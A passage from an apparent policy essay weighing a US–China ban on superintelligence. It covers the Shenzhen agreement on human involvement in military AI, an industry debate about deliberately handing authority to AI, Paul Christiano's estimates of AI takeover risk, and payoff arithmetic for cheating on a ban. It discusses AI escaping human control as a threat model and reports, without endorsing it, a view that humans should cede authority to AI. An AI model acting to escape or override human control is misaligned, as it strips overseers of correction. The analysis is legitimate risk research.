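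The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The agreement is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise about nuclear launches, but it probably requires neither country to give up much, since neither is known to want machines that start wars. Bessent added that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

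China speaks more favorably of joint rules. In Shenzhen Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control, and in July he had argued for shared technical standards. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China is also building its own chip industry, and Bessent said it had ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy. Xi may sincerely fear losing control of AI, but a country that is behind would also benefit from rules that slowed the leader, so his speeches are weak evidence of what China would give up.

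### Handing over control on purpose

The control argument depends on governments seeing a loss of control as a disaster. In November 2026 people in the AI industry argued about whether it always would be. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once doing so is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the machine has fewer accidents, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the company replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

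Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might make sense to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI on its own (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta also opposed one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

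Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the executives' stated positions are close. Earlier in the year, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed calls for caution about AI that improves itself. Those calls fall well short of a ban, and their companies are still competing to build more capable models. An executive who alone promised to stop would face the same choice as state A.

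A government that came to trust AI's decisions more than its own would no longer count a handover as a loss of 100, and the argument for a ban would no longer hold. This problem did not arise with biological weapons in 1969, because germs could not make decisions for a government. A handover could also happen through many small decisions, none of which a ban on "superintelligence" would clearly cover.

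### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a Toronto lecture in November, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, he said in an interview that the risk over the next year was about 10 percent, and significantly more if developers raced ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down.

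These numbers are one expert's judgement, and he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. If only a superintelligence could take over, a takeover risk of more than 10 percent and a one in three chance of building a superintelligence imply, roughly, that developers who built one would lose control of it more than 30 percent of the time. That is far above the 9 percent at which a state acting alone should abstain in the worked example.

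Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, rather than starting with a treaty. He expects that protection to take at least several months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a laboratory later slowed down for safety, China could steal its work and carry on, so weak security would remove the option of stopping. He admitted that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

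### The best case on each side

Supporters of a ban can point out that cheating would be dangerous for the state that cheats. The Soviet Union risked little by making germ weapons in secret, apart from accidents such as the one at Sverdlovsk. A state that secretly built a superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of losing control would expect a payoff of −12 in the example, compared with 0 if it kept its promise. Leaders who care mainly about staying in power, as the Chinese Communist Party's presumably do, have a strong reason not to create something that could remove them. The United States and China also have most of the leading developers, so an agreement could start with two governments.

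Opponents can reply that this protects a ban only if every party believes in the danger. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent gains 4.5 by cheating, and no one can prove its estimate wrong. The most confident state would be the most likely to build in secret, and it might also be the least careful. Opponents add that a country with a secure lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, while one that had stopped early would have no say in how others proceeded. A ban would also delay new medicines, and nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins.

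The opponents have the better account of what governments now want, and the supporters have a good account of what governments would want if they believed Christiano's estimates. Statements about human control would not show that governments had come round to his view, because they cost almost nothing. Better evidence would be:

- the United States or China limiting its own leading developers before the other had agreed to do so
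- either one letting foreigners monitor its largest data centres
- intelligence estimates, if they became public, in which officials put the chance of losing control well above 9 percent
- a government accepting a large loss of revenue for its AI companies
- Washington offering to ease its chip restrictions in return for limits on training

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could begin by agreeing on what "superintelligence" means, since nobody can check a limit on something the parties have not defined.
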